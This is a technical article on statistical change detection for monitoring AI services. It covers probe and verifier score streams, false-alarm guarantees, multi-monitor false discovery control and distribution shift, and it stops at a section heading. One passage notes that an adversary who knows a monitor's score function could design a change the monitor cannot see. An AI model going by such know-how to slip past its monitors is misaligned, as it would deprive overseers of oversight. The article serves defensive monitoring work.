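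In the flag bet, for example, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by about 0.00031 per exchange at the normal flag rate of 0.1%. After a million exchanges at that rate, the gambler has almost nothing left. If the rate then rises to 0.2%, the logarithm rises by 0.00039 per exchange, so the gambler needs about 800,000 more exchanges to recover the loss and reach a wealth of 20. If the rate had been 0.2% from the start, 7,700 exchanges would have been enough.

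Liu and colleagues avoid this loss by dividing the initial unit of wealth among infinitely many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each gambler keeps their share in cash until their starting time. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing, but has a small share because all the shares must add up to one. The shares shrink slightly faster than 1/s, where s is the starting time, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change instead of in proportion to it.

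No method can avoid this logarithmic growth under a lifetime guarantee. The monitor has to spread a 5% chance of a false alarm over an unlimited future, so the chance it can allow around exchange t must shrink as t grows, and later alarms require stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues prove that for every large t, some change between exchanges t and 2t has an expected delay of at least the order of ln(t/α)/I, where I is the information rate. This bound holds even if the developer knows both distributions exactly.

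### Restarting the evidence at every exchange

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) instead give every new gambler a full unit of wealth. After n exchanges, n gamblers have started, and their expected total wealth is at most n if nothing has changed. The total is an e-detector, meaning that its expected value when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of exchanges by then. As with the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, raising the alarm when the total reaches γ therefore guarantees an average run length of at least γ. The threshold has the same form as Ville's, but a threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 exchanges between false alarms, so developers need thresholds in the thousands or millions.

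The monitor doesn't have to track each gambler separately if all of them place the same bets. It can update either the total or the wealth of the richest gambler:

new total = b(X) × (old total + 1)

new maximum = b(X) × max(old maximum, 1)

If b is the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, these are the Shiryaev-Roberts and CUSUM rules. The e-detector extends their run-length guarantee to any bet whose expected value is at most one under every baseline the developer wants to allow. With the flag bet and a threshold of one million, the average run length is at least one million exchanges for any mix of hours, provided each hour's flag rate is at most 0.1%.

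The table compares the approaches for a rise in the flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The last two columns include only the wealth of a gambler who starts right after the change. Gamblers who start at nearby times would shorten the delay for any rule that adds up their wealth.

| Quiet exchanges before the change | One gambler, 5% lifetime limit | Divided wealth, 5% lifetime limit | E-detector, run length of one million |
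|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,700 | 10,000 | 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 16,000 | 44,000 | 36,000 |
| 1 million | 800,000 | 58,000 | 36,000 |
| 1 billion | 795 million | 78,000 | 36,000 |

On a service with a million exchanges a day, a billion exchanges is almost three years. The divided wealth then takes an hour longer than the e-detector to detect a change, but it limits the chance of any false alarm in those years to 5%, while the e-detector's guarantee allows one a day. A lifetime guarantee may therefore be practical for changes that a developer can tolerate for an hour or two. It covers only one run, though, and a developer who restarts the monitor after an alarm accepts another 5% chance of a false alarm.

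Shin and colleagues recommend the total over the maximum when the baseline varies. The total is never smaller, so with the same threshold it never alarms later. A developer could lower the threshold for the maximum, but would need to know the baseline well to find a lower threshold that is still safe. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a developer can use one monitor to bet on both a doubling and a tenfold rise in the flag rate.

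Shin and colleagues showed how little the method assumes by applying it to the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin before any improvement was −1 or worse. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the monitor raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned.

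If the developer has no upper limit for the baseline, the monitor can compare the stream with its own past. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use ranges that contain the true average at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. Their method computes one range forwards from the first observation and another backwards from the latest, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap. If each range fails with probability at most α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α). But the method needs enough observations before the change to estimate the normal average.

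### Ranking scores instead of modelling them

Another way to avoid a model of the baseline is to use only the rank of each new score among earlier ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give the standard formula for the conformal p-value of a new score, given n earlier scores:

p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1)

The counts include the new score itself, so at least one score always equals it. The number u is drawn at random between 0 and 1 to break ties. Suppose nine earlier exchanges scored 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.35, and a new one scores 0.15. Two scores are higher, and only the new score equals 0.15. If u is 0.4, then p = (2 + 0.4)/10 = 0.24.

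If the new score is equally likely to take any rank, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A gambler can therefore bet on p without knowing the baseline. For example, a bet could pay 1.5 − p, which averages one if nothing has changed and is higher for unusually high scores. The p-value of 0.24 multiplies the wealth by 1.26. The wealth from a series of such bets is a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, so Ville's inequality applies here too.

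The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the same scores is equally likely. Independent scores from one distribution are exchangeable. If scores tend to rise over time or similar scores come in clusters, some orderings are more likely than others and the guarantee no longer applies.

In the usual version, each new score joins the set that later scores are ranked against. After a change, that set fills with changed scores, so new ones soon look normal. A fixed reference set prevents this but makes the ranks depend on one another. If the nine reference scores happen to be low, every later score will tend to rank high.

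Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the exact dependence between ranks. With nine reference scores, a new score can have any of ten ranks. If t − 1 new scores have arrived and N of them had a given rank, the next one has that rank with probability (1 + N)/(9 + t). The first new score therefore exceeds every reference score with probability 1/10, but if five in a row have done so, the sixth does with probability 6/15, or 40%. The probability of five such scores in a row would be 1 in 100,000 if ranks were independent, but it is actually about 1 in 2,000. Kuang and Xia base their bets on these corrected probabilities, which restores the lifetime guarantee.

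An earlier method by Shaer and colleagues charges the gambler a small tax on every bet to allow for errors in the reference set. Liu and colleagues keep the tax but divide the wealth among starting times. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores and a shift of one standard deviation, the earlier method's median delay rose from 24 observations for an immediate change to 216 for a change after 4,000 normal observations. To detect 90% of those late changes, the earlier method needed 245 observations, while Liu and colleagues' method needed 72. Their method also detected a switch to corrupted photographs faster when the scores came from an image classifier.

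All these guarantees limit false alarms but don't ensure that a shift is detected. A bet on high or low ranks gains nothing on average if scores spread out equally in both directions, so Kuang and Xia add a second bet on how far each rank lies from the middle. No bet on ranks can detect a change that leaves the distribution of the score unchanged. According to *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), an adversary who knows the score function could design such a change.

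### Daily cycles and repeated requests

Real traffic is unlikely to be exchangeable. Suppose the flag rate is 0.05% for 16 hours of the day and 0.2% for the 8 hours of the night, when people ask for different things. The daily average is 0.1%. A developer who uses that average as the baseline and bets on a rise to 0.2% will get a false alarm about 36,000 exchanges into the night, or 51 minutes if a million exchanges are spread evenly over the day. If the monitor restarts after each alarm, it will raise about nine false alarms every night instead of the intended one a day.

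The developer could restore the guarantee by using 0.2% as the upper limit, but the monitor would then miss a fourfold rise during the day. A better option would be to use a separate limit for each hour, or to rank each score against scores from the same hour on earlier days. Both methods assume only that one Tuesday at 3 a.m. resembles another, although holidays and product launches can break even this weaker assumption.

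A change in the mix of topics has a similar effect. Leong set the threshold of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor on one source of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mix of five, including code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of the creative writing. Recalibrating on a representative sample brought it down to 2.6%. The experiment used one text classifier, but a probe could have the same problem if its scores depend on topic.

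Repeated requests from one user can set off a false alarm even faster. Suppose a novelist sends a crime story scene by scene, and each scene has a p-value of 0.05. With the payout 1.5 − p, every scene multiplies the wealth by 1.45. A gambler who starts betting at the first scene has more than 20 after the ninth. Nine p-values that low in a row would be almost impossible if the scores were independent, but they are ordinary when one user keeps to one subject.

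Leong suggests using only some of the exchanges in each session, but warns that this may reduce the dependence without making the scores exchangeable. Ranking each user's daily averages, as suggested earlier for CUSUM, would still leave accounts that work together dependent on one another. Anthropic wanted to find that dependence in the distillation campaigns against Claude, so an alarm caused by repetition can be useful. Prinster and colleagues also describe weighted conformal martingales, which adjust for some expected shifts.

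### Accumulated evidence or one calibrated threshold

Developers can also apply betting to a single task. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, a paper first released in December 2025, monitor agents with a verifier, a model that scores each step according to how likely the task is to succeed. An alarm predicts failure, so a false alarm is one on a task that would have succeeded. The evidence after t steps is the likelihood ratio

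Mₜ = (density of the t scores in failed tasks) / (density of the t scores in successful tasks)

With the true densities, M is an e-process, and the threshold 1/α limits false alarms to at most a fraction α of successful tasks. Sadhuka and colleagues don't know the densities, so they estimate the ratio with a separate classifier for each step. The estimated ratio can have an expected value above one, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies.

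They therefore calibrate the threshold on whole tasks. They record the highest value of M in each successful calibration task and choose a threshold from the ranked values, as Tong and colleagues do for single scores. To keep the overall false alarm rate at or below α, they allow 0.9α for the threshold and 0.1α for the risk of an unlucky calibration set. For α = 5%, this requires at least 116 successful tasks.

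Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on three mathematics datasets (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The calibrated version stayed within its false alarm budget on all six datasets. A variant of the 1/α rule, which lowers the threshold at the last step by a random amount, stayed within budget only on MedQA and GSM8k. The table gives results for HotpotQA at a budget of 40%, which is far looser than most services would accept.

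| Rule | False alarm rate | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score below 0.4 at any step | 60% | 84% |
| Accumulated evidence, 1/α variant | 41% | 84% |
| Accumulated evidence, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The two calibrated rules differed greatly in both detection rate and false alarm rate. The rule that used the verifier's score had less than a third of the false alarm rate it was allowed. The verifier on this dataset wrote its probabilities as text, so many tasks may have had the same lowest score, which would leave few thresholds to choose from. Some of the difference in detection may therefore come from coarse scores rather than from a lack of accumulation.

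Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of E-valuator with single thresholds on the verifier's score. On MATH, they monitored Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which solved 26%. The version with the 1/α threshold detected the most wrong solutions at small budgets, but its false alarm rate for the Mistral model exceeded budgets of 5% and 10%. The calibrated version stayed within budget and detected about as many wrong solutions as a single threshold with the same kind of guarantee.

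The two harm datasets were FineHarm, which contains single responses, and Anthropic's Red Teaming data, which contains longer conversations with people trying to provoke harmful output. The table compares calibrated E-valuator with single thresholds.

| Dataset | Higher detection rate | Earlier alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | About equal | Single threshold |
| FineHarm | Single threshold | Single threshold |
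| Anthropic Red Teaming | Accumulated evidence | Single threshold |

A single score from the specialised verifier for FineHarm may already have contained most of the evidence. The scores on the Red Teaming conversations were weaker, so there was more to gain from accumulating them.

The two studies' results on speed conflict. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a method that accumulates evidence halted failing tasks sooner. On MATH with a 30% budget, it took 5.5 steps on average, while every other method took at least 6.8. Schirmer and colleagues found the opposite, but they measured delay only for failures that a method detected. A method that also catches the harder failures late in a task will look slower by that measure. The studies also used different agents and verifiers.

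Both studies monitored verifier scores, not activations. Schirmer and colleagues came closest to monitoring a model's internals when they replaced the verifier with the probabilities that the Mistral model had assigned to its own tokens. At a budget of about 30%, this change lowered detection from over 90% to about 50% for all the monitors. The quality of the score mattered far more than the choice between accumulation and a single threshold.

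For single tasks, a calibrated threshold is safer than 1/α because it corrects for errors in the estimated likelihood ratio. Calibrating a threshold for a whole stream is much harder because each calibration example is an entire monitoring period. Limiting the chance of a false alarm in a month to 5%, with 95% confidence, would take 59 independent harmless months, or almost five years of data. An e-detector needs no such data, but the developer has to justify an upper limit on the normal rate that holds at every hour.

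## Running many monitors at once

The alarm rules described so far apply to a single stream of scores. A developer will usually have many streams, because any number of probes can read the same activations with little extra computation. Reading ten properties, such as harmful intent or deception, at 20 layers each gives 200 streams, and dividing the users into groups multiplies that number. Each stream can produce false alarms, and under rules that check continuously, it can do so at every exchange. Statisticians have studied this problem mainly for networks of sensors, using theory and simulated data. None of the studies of multiple streams below used a language model's activations.

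### How 200 monitors shorten the run length

Suppose 200 independent monitors score every exchange, and each has an average run length of one million exchanges. The time to a false alarm is roughly exponential for each monitor. As Xie and Siegmund (2012) note in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, the shortest of several independent exponential times is also exponential. Its rate is the sum of the separate rates, so the first false alarm comes on average after

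1,000,000 / 200 = 5,000 exchanges

A service with a million exchanges a day would get 200 false alarms a day instead of one. Dividing the users into five equal groups would raise the number of monitors to 1,000 but wouldn't change the number of false alarms. Each monitor would see only a fifth of the traffic, so it would raise a false alarm about once every five million exchanges across the service.

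To restore an overall run length of one million, each monitor needs a run length of 200 million. The safe CUSUM threshold is the logarithm of the run length, so it becomes

ln 200,000,000 = ln 1,000,000 + ln 200 = 13.8 + 5.3 = 19.1

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, so it increases by 5.3/13.8, or about 38%. For a shift of half a standard deviation, it rises from 110 exchanges to 153. Even 20,000 monitors would raise the threshold by only 9.9 nats and the delay by 72%.

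Probes that read the same activations are not independent, so their false alarms will often coincide. If all 200 monitors were identical, the first false alarm would still take a million exchanges on average without any correction. The correction of 5.3 nats is safe for correlated monitors, under a condition discussed below, but it may be larger than necessary.

### Three ways to count errors

A longer run length makes false alarms rarer, but it doesn't limit how many of the monitors on a report are there by mistake. Suppose a rule reports a list of N monitors whose scores have supposedly changed, and V of those have not changed. Statisticians use three measures of error:

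- Family-wise error rate: the probability that V is at least 1.
- Per-family error rate: the expected value of V.
- False discovery rate: the expected value of V/N, counted as zero when the list is empty.

For example, suppose a rule reports nothing half of the time and lists ten monitors the other half, one of them wrongly. Its family-wise error rate is 50%, its per-family error rate is 0.5, and its false discovery rate is 5%. The per-family rate suits a developer who opens a separate investigation for every monitor on the list, while the false discovery rate suits a developer who can tolerate a few wasted investigations as long as most are worthwhile.

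### A false discovery rate of one

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no rule with a finite average run length can keep the false discovery rate below one in the worst case. Suppose no stream ever changes. If the average run length is finite, an alarm eventually occurs with probability one. At that moment the list of flagged monitors has at least one entry, and every entry is a false alarm. V/N is therefore one, and so is its expected value, the false discovery rate. The family-wise error rate is also one, because the list is certain to contain a false alarm.

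A longer run length only postpones the false report. Waiting until five monitors are on the list doesn't help either, since all five would be false alarms. The worst case is realistic, because people normally look at a report when the alarm sounds.

A rule can avoid this result only if its average run length is infinite, as it is under a lifetime guarantee. Halme and Koivunen describe rules of this kind that run a CUSUM on each stream and raise the thresholds over time, so late changes take longer to detect.

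### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise in which the permitted error grows with the time spent monitoring. They call the measure error over patience:

error over patience = largest value of (error when monitoring stops) / (expected number of exchanges until it stops)

The largest value is over all possible change-points and all rules for stopping that have a finite expected duration. The error can be any of the three measures above. If error over patience is at most α, and monitoring lasts at most B exchanges on average, the error is at most αB. To keep the error within a budget q, the developer therefore sets

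α = q / B

For a false discovery rate of 5% over a one-day period with a million exchanges, α is 0.05/1,000,000, or 0.00000005. The developer can then stop at the first alarm, the third alarm, or midnight, and can choose when to stop while watching the scores.

The guarantee holds only if monitoring stays within the expected duration. If monitoring has no fixed end, the first alarm in unchanged traffic takes at least 1/α exchanges on average, which is 20 million here. At that length, the limit αB reaches 100% and gives no protection, as the proof above requires. Restarting every morning also renews the false-alarm budget, so the developer could expect up to 1.5 false reports in 30 days of unchanged traffic. A budget of 5% for the whole month requires B = 30 million, which adds ln 30, or 3.4 nats, to the thresholds.

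### e-d-BH on five monitors

To control error over patience, Dandapanthula and Ramdas give each stream an e-detector, the running total of evidence whose expected value in unchanged traffic is at most the expected number of exchanges. They then apply a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a 1995 method for choosing among many test results. The combination, e-d-BH, works as follows for K monitors:

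1. Rank the monitors from the most evidence to the least.
2. Compare the evidence at each rank r with K/(αr).
3. Find the lowest-placed monitor that reaches its threshold.
4. Report that monitor and every monitor ranked above it.

Suppose a developer has five monitors, a 5% budget and an expected duration of 1,000 exchanges. Then α is 0.00005, and K/α is 100,000.

| Rank | Monitor | Evidence | Threshold | Reached |
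|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful intent | 84,000 | 100,000 | No |
| 2 | Deception | 61,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| 3 | Planted instructions | 35,000 | 33,333 | Yes |
| 4 | Flattery | 12,000 | 25,000 | No |
| 5 | Self-harm | 3 | 20,000 | No |

The planted-instructions monitor is the lowest-ranked one to reach its threshold, so e-d-BH reports it and the two monitors ranked above it. These include harmful intent, although its evidence is below the threshold in its own row. At the same level, the simpler rule, e-d-Bonferroni, reports a monitor only if its evidence reaches 100,000, so it reports none of the three.

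The lower thresholds are safe because a longer list dilutes each mistake. If the list has N monitors, each one on it has evidence M of at least K/(αN). Rearranging this gives

1/N ≤ αM/K

Each wrongly listed monitor adds 1/N to the false share of the list, so the false share is at most α/K times the total evidence of the unchanged monitors. There are at most K unchanged monitors, and the expected evidence of each is at most the expected duration, so the false discovery rate is at most α times the expected duration. In e-d-Bonferroni, each wrongly listed monitor counts as 1, which is at most αM/K because its evidence M has reached K/α. The same argument therefore limits the expected number of wrongly listed monitors, which is the per-family error rate, and with it the family-wise error rate.

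These guarantees apply to the current list. If the evidence for planted instructions falls to 30,000 at the next exchange, its monitor drops off the list and only the top two remain. A log of every monitor ever listed could contain a larger share of mistakes.

Real changes also make it easier for false alarms to enter an e-d-BH list. If nine monitors have changed, the guaranteed average time to the first wrongly listed monitor falls from 1/α to a tenth of that, whereas with e-d-Bonferroni it doesn't fall. This matters for probes because many may measure nearly the same thing. If 19 probes for harmful intent at different layers all respond to one real change, the list can include an unrelated false alarm and still be 95% correct. A developer can avoid this by combining the layers into one score per property before applying e-d-BH.

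Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared the two rules on 100 simulated streams of independent normal scores. Either 10 or 50 of the streams shifted by half a standard deviation after 100 observations. Both rules had a 5% budget for 400 observations. The table also includes a separate alarm on each stream, with thresholds that account for the 400 observations but not for the number of streams. The delay is the average number of observations until a rule had 80% of the changed streams on its list at once.

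| Rule | Any false alarm in 400 unchanged observations | Delay, 10 streams changed | Delay, 50 streams changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate alarms | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |

e-d-BH became faster when more streams changed, because its thresholds fell as the list grew. Its early reports were far from complete, however. In a similar simulation with 50 changed streams, the first report came about 29 observations after the change and correctly named only two of them on average. A developer shouldn't read the first list as a full account of what has changed.

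### What correlated monitors require

Neither rule requires the monitors to be independent, because the proof only adds expected values, and the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated. *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates* (Bartroff and Song, 2013) describes an older method for many streams. Its error limit grows with the logarithm of the number of streams when their dependence is unknown.

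Each e-detector must still be valid given the past scores of all the monitors, not only its own. In betting terms, the expected payout on an unchanged stream must be at most one, given all those scores. Two probes that score the same exchange at the same time can be correlated in any way without breaking this condition, but one monitor's past scores must not reveal another's future scores.

*Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives an example in which a guarantee for one data stream fails because the decision to stop uses information from another. A gambler starts with a wealth of one and bets on fair coin tosses. Heads multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.5, so the expected wealth stays at one. A second stream shows each toss one step early. The gambler always takes the first bet, but takes the second only if the second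 stream shows heads. The four equally likely results are 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 and 0.5, which average 1.25 instead of one, although each stream on its own is a series of fair tosses.

Activation monitors could break the condition in a similar way if they run at different speeds. If a probe scores each exchange immediately and a slower classifier scores it an hour later, the probe's current scores help predict the classifier's next ones. The developer can prevent this by updating all the evidence together, once every monitor has scored the exchange.

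Repeated requests from one user are harder to handle. A harm probe may flag 0.1% of exchanges overall but 5% of those that follow a suspicious exchange from the same user. If another probe has just marked a suspicious exchange, the flag bet from the previous section has an expected payout of about 1.05 on the next exchange, even though the stream hasn't changed. The upper limit on the normal flag rate therefore has to hold after any recent scores on any monitor, a stronger assumption than a single stream needs.

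If the developer can't justify the condition, Wang and colleagues offer a correction for e-processes, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. One version takes the square root of the highest evidence so far and subtracts one, so evidence of 10,000 counts as 99. With 200 monitors and a 5% false discovery rate, a monitor needs evidence of 4,000 to be the only one on the list. The correction raises this to about 16 million, which roughly doubles the delay.

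### Has anything changed, or which monitors?

A developer may first want to know only whether anything has changed. A rule for this can add up weak evidence from many streams without deciding which of them to report. If ten independent monitors each shift by half a standard deviation, their combined information rate is 1.25 nats per exchange, compared with 0.125 for one monitor. With a run length of one million, a CUSUM designed in advance for those ten monitors would need about 11 exchanges to detect the shift, compared with 110 for a CUSUM on one of them.

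In practice, the developer doesn't know which streams will change. In 2010, Yajun Mei proposed a rule that runs a CUSUM on every stream and raises an alarm when the sum of the CUSUM statistics reaches a threshold. *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014) reports that this rule approaches the shortest possible delay for every set of changed streams, if the streams are independent and their distributions are known. That result applies to very long run lengths. At ordinary run lengths, noise from the unchanged streams in the sum can delay detection.

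Xie and Siegmund reduce this noise by assuming that only a fraction p of the streams has changed. For each possible change-point, they compute the evidence g in each stream and add up

ln(1 − p + p × e^g)

over all the streams. With p = 0.1, evidence of 1 counts as only 0.16, while evidence of 8 counts as 5.7. Weak evidence, which is mostly noise, hardly contributes. They compared this rule with Mei's and with one that looks only at the stream with the most evidence. The table gives the average delays for 100 independent streams, a shift of one standard deviation and a run length of 5,000.

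| Streams changed | Strongest stream only | Xie and Siegmund | Mei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 53.2 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Watching only the strongest stream was best when a single stream had changed and worst when ten or more had. Mei's rule may do better than it does in the table when streams change at different times, because the change-point is estimated separately for each stream's CUSUM.

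Identifying which streams changed takes longer because evidence from one stream can't show that another has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove this for independent streams by comparing two cases that differ only in whether one stream changes. The other streams look the same in both cases, so only that stream's scores can distinguish the cases. However many streams change, a rule needs about ln(1/α) nats of evidence from each stream before it can safely identify that stream as changed. The delays of e-d-BH and e-d-Bonferroni both approach the resulting minimum as α goes to zero.

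Their simulations show how much this slows detection. They used 50 independent streams, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, and thresholds that gave every rule an average run length of about 1,000. The table shows the average delay until the first alarm.

| Rule | 5 streams changed | 25 streams changed |
|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 44.1 | 27.9 |
| Mei | 37.2 | 8.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund | 33.9 | 9.1 |

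With five changed streams, e-d-BH took 17% longer than Mei's rule to detect the change. With 25, it took more than three times as long. Xie and Siegmund's rule raised an alarm before the change in about 9% of runs, compared with about 3% for the other three, so its delays look slightly shorter than they should.

Adding up evidence would probably help less with activation probes than it did with these independent streams, because probes for one property at neighbouring layers may largely repeat each other. Summing their evidence then causes extra false alarms, as repeated scores do in a single CUSUM. A developer who uses Mei's rule on such probes should set its threshold using long stretches of real traffic, with all the probes running together.

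Dandapanthula and Ramdas also describe a global alarm that works with correlated monitors under the same condition as e-d-BH. The alarm sounds when the sum of the e-detectors reaches K/α, which guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. In the example with five monitors, the sum is about 192,000, above the required 100,000. But this rule gains little from many weak signals, because e-detectors grow exponentially and the largest few make up most of the sum. Mei's rule adds up their logarithms instead.

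A developer can run a global alarm to detect a shift quickly and e-d-BH to identify which monitors are responsible. Splitting the false alarm budget equally between the two procedures adds only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to each threshold.

### Reports at fixed times

Some teams review their monitors on a schedule, such as every Monday at nine. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, control the false discovery rate at each scheduled review. After t exchanges without a change, the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic for each stream has an expected value of t, so they divide it by t to get a value whose expectation is at most one. Applying the same ranking procedure to these values keeps the false discovery rate at or below α at any time chosen in advance, however long the monitors have been running.

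The method also lets developers add and remove monitors over time, provided that they set a maximum number in advance and don't use future scores to choose which monitors to run. For example, a developer could switch off a probe after an alarm or add one for a new kind of misuse. But the method requires the score distributions before and after a change, which Lee and colleagues assume are known.

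The basic method is cautious. Its false discovery rate never exceeded 1.3% in a simulation of 100 correlated streams with large shifts, where the limit was 10%. A version that assumes independence over time and positive correlation between streams came closer to the limit, at 8.1%, and missed far fewer changes. Probes on the same activations may well meet the correlation assumption, but exchanges from one user don't meet the independence assumption.

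The guarantee doesn't cover a report that the developer reads because an alarm has just sounded. Dandapanthula and Ramdas demonstrate this with a 2013 rule by Gandy and Lau, which also controls the false discovery rate at fixed times. On 100 unchanged streams with a 5% limit, the rule's false discovery rate was about 5% at each of three fixed times. When they stopped at the first alarm within 400 observations, it was 91%, because the small chances of a false report had accumulated. For the method of Lee and colleagues, the rate rose from 0.15% at observation 400 to 5.9% at the first alarm, which is still above the 5% limit.

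If the developer wants a 5% limit at every moment, including the moment of an alarm, Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that e-d-BH can use e-processes instead of e-detectors. Each e-process divides one unit of wealth among all possible starting times, as in the method of Liu and colleagues. If starting time s gets a share of 1/(s(s + 1)), detecting a change after s exchanges requires about 2 ln s nats of extra evidence.

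The table compares the options for 200 monitors when one of them shifts by half a standard deviation. The delays are approximate and are based only on evidence that arrives after the change.

| Guarantee | Delay after 1 million quiet exchanges | Delay after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Run length of one million for each monitor | 110 | 110 |
| Run length of one million overall | 153 | 153 |
| 5% false discoveries, expected duration of one billion | 232 | 232 |
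| 5% false discoveries at fixed times | 177 | 232 |
| 5% false discoveries at any time | 287 | 398 |

Halme and Koivunen warn that strict control of false discoveries brings large delays, but the added delay depends on how clear the shift is. For a shift this clear, the strictest guarantee adds fewer than 300 exchanges to the delay, even after a billion quiet ones, or about 25 seconds at a million exchanges a day. For a fainter change, in which only 1% of the traffic shifts by one standard deviation, the delay after a billion quiet exchanges rises from about four hours with no correction to about 14 hours with the strictest guarantee.

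## Changes in who uses the system and what they ask

Scores often change because different people are using a service, or because the same people want different things. Whether to raise an alarm depends on what has changed. Statisticians classify these changes by how they affect the input x (here, an exchange) and its label y (here, harmful or harmless).

### Inputs, prevalence and meaning

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. When schools reopen in September, a chatbot gets more homework questions and fewer requests for travel plans, but each kind of question is as harmless as it was in July.

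The prevalence of harmful requests can also change. Suppose members of a criminal forum recommend the chatbot for writing phishing emails, and twice as many people ask for them in much the same words as before. Statisticians call this a label shift if harmful requests as a group look the same as before and so do harmless ones. The monitor's false positive rate and detection rate then stay the same, but a larger share of its flags are true. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 80%, a rise in prevalence from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 raises that share from 7% to 14%. The flag rate rises only from 0.108% to 0.116%. A CUSUM designed for that rise, with the safe threshold of 13.8 used earlier, would take more than four million exchanges to detect it. That threshold guarantees an average run length of at least one million exchanges, but for such a small rise the actual average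 is far longer. Lowering the threshold until the average run length was one million would cut the delay to roughly 300,000 exchanges.

In a concept shift, the same input gets a different label. Suppose that before an election, a provider bans speeches written in a candidate's voice. Requests for these speeches, which used to be acceptable, are now violations. If people keep sending the same requests, the model computes the same activations and the probe gives the same scores, so no alarm rule based on the scores can detect the change, however long it runs.

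Real changes often combine these types. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) gives a medical example in which a flu season changes how many patients have a disease while mutations change its symptoms. Developers usually can't verify from unlabelled traffic that a change is purely a covariate shift or purely a label shift.

### When coding grows from 20% to 30% of traffic

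Suppose a monitor flags 0.3% of coding exchanges and 0.05% of all others. A new programming tool then brings in more coders, and nothing else changes.

| Group | Share before | Share after | Flag rate | Flags per million before | Flags per million after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 30% | 0.3% | 600 | 900 |
| Everything else | 80% | 70% | 0.05% | 400 | 350 |
| All traffic | 100% | 100% | 0.1%, then 0.125% | 1,000 | 1,250 |

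The overall flag rate rises by a quarter even though neither group has changed. With the same safe threshold of 13.8, a CUSUM designed for that rise would raise an alarm after about 477,000 exchanges, or about 11 hours at a million exchanges a day. The alarm would be correct, since the stream has changed, but an investigator looking for new misuse would find none.

The developer could instead run one CUSUM on coding and another on everything else. Both flag rates stay at their old values, so neither sum tends to rise. Separate monitors can also detect real changes sooner. If the flag rate for coding doubled to 0.6% while coding still made up 20% of traffic, the overall rate would rise from 0.1% to 0.16%, and a CUSUM on all traffic would need about 91,000 exchanges to detect it. The coding CUSUM would need about 12,000 coding exchanges, which arrive within 59,000 exchanges of total traffic.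 Splitting the traffic this way doesn't change the guaranteed limit on false alarms.

Reweighting keeps a single monitor but counts each exchange according to how common its group used to be:

weight = old share of the group / new share of the group

A coding exchange now counts 20/30, or 0.67 times, and any other exchange counts 80/70, or 1.14 times. The reweighted flag rate is

0.3 × 0.67 × 0.3% + 0.7 × 1.14 × 0.05% = 0.06% + 0.04% = 0.1%

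which is the old rate. Reweighting becomes imprecise when the mix changes a lot. If coding grew to 90% of traffic, each remaining exchange would count eight times, and by a standard approximation a million exchanges would be worth only about 155,000. A single average can also hide changes that cancel out. If the flag rate for coding rose to 0.4% and the rate for everything else fell to 0.025%, the reweighted rate would still be 0.1%, while separate monitors would pick up both changes.

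Both methods depend on the developer's choice of groups. If security researchers make up a growing share of the coders, the flag rate within coding may rise only because the mix of users has changed, and the developer would have to divide the group again. By design, neither method detects the growth of a group, which may itself be the problem. In the distillation campaigns against Claude, the telling sign was a surge of requests for a narrow skill. A developer should therefore also monitor each group's share of requests. A CUSUM on the share of coding requests would detect growth from 20% to 30% after about 490 exchanges, long before it showed in the flag rate.

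### From short prompts to long ones

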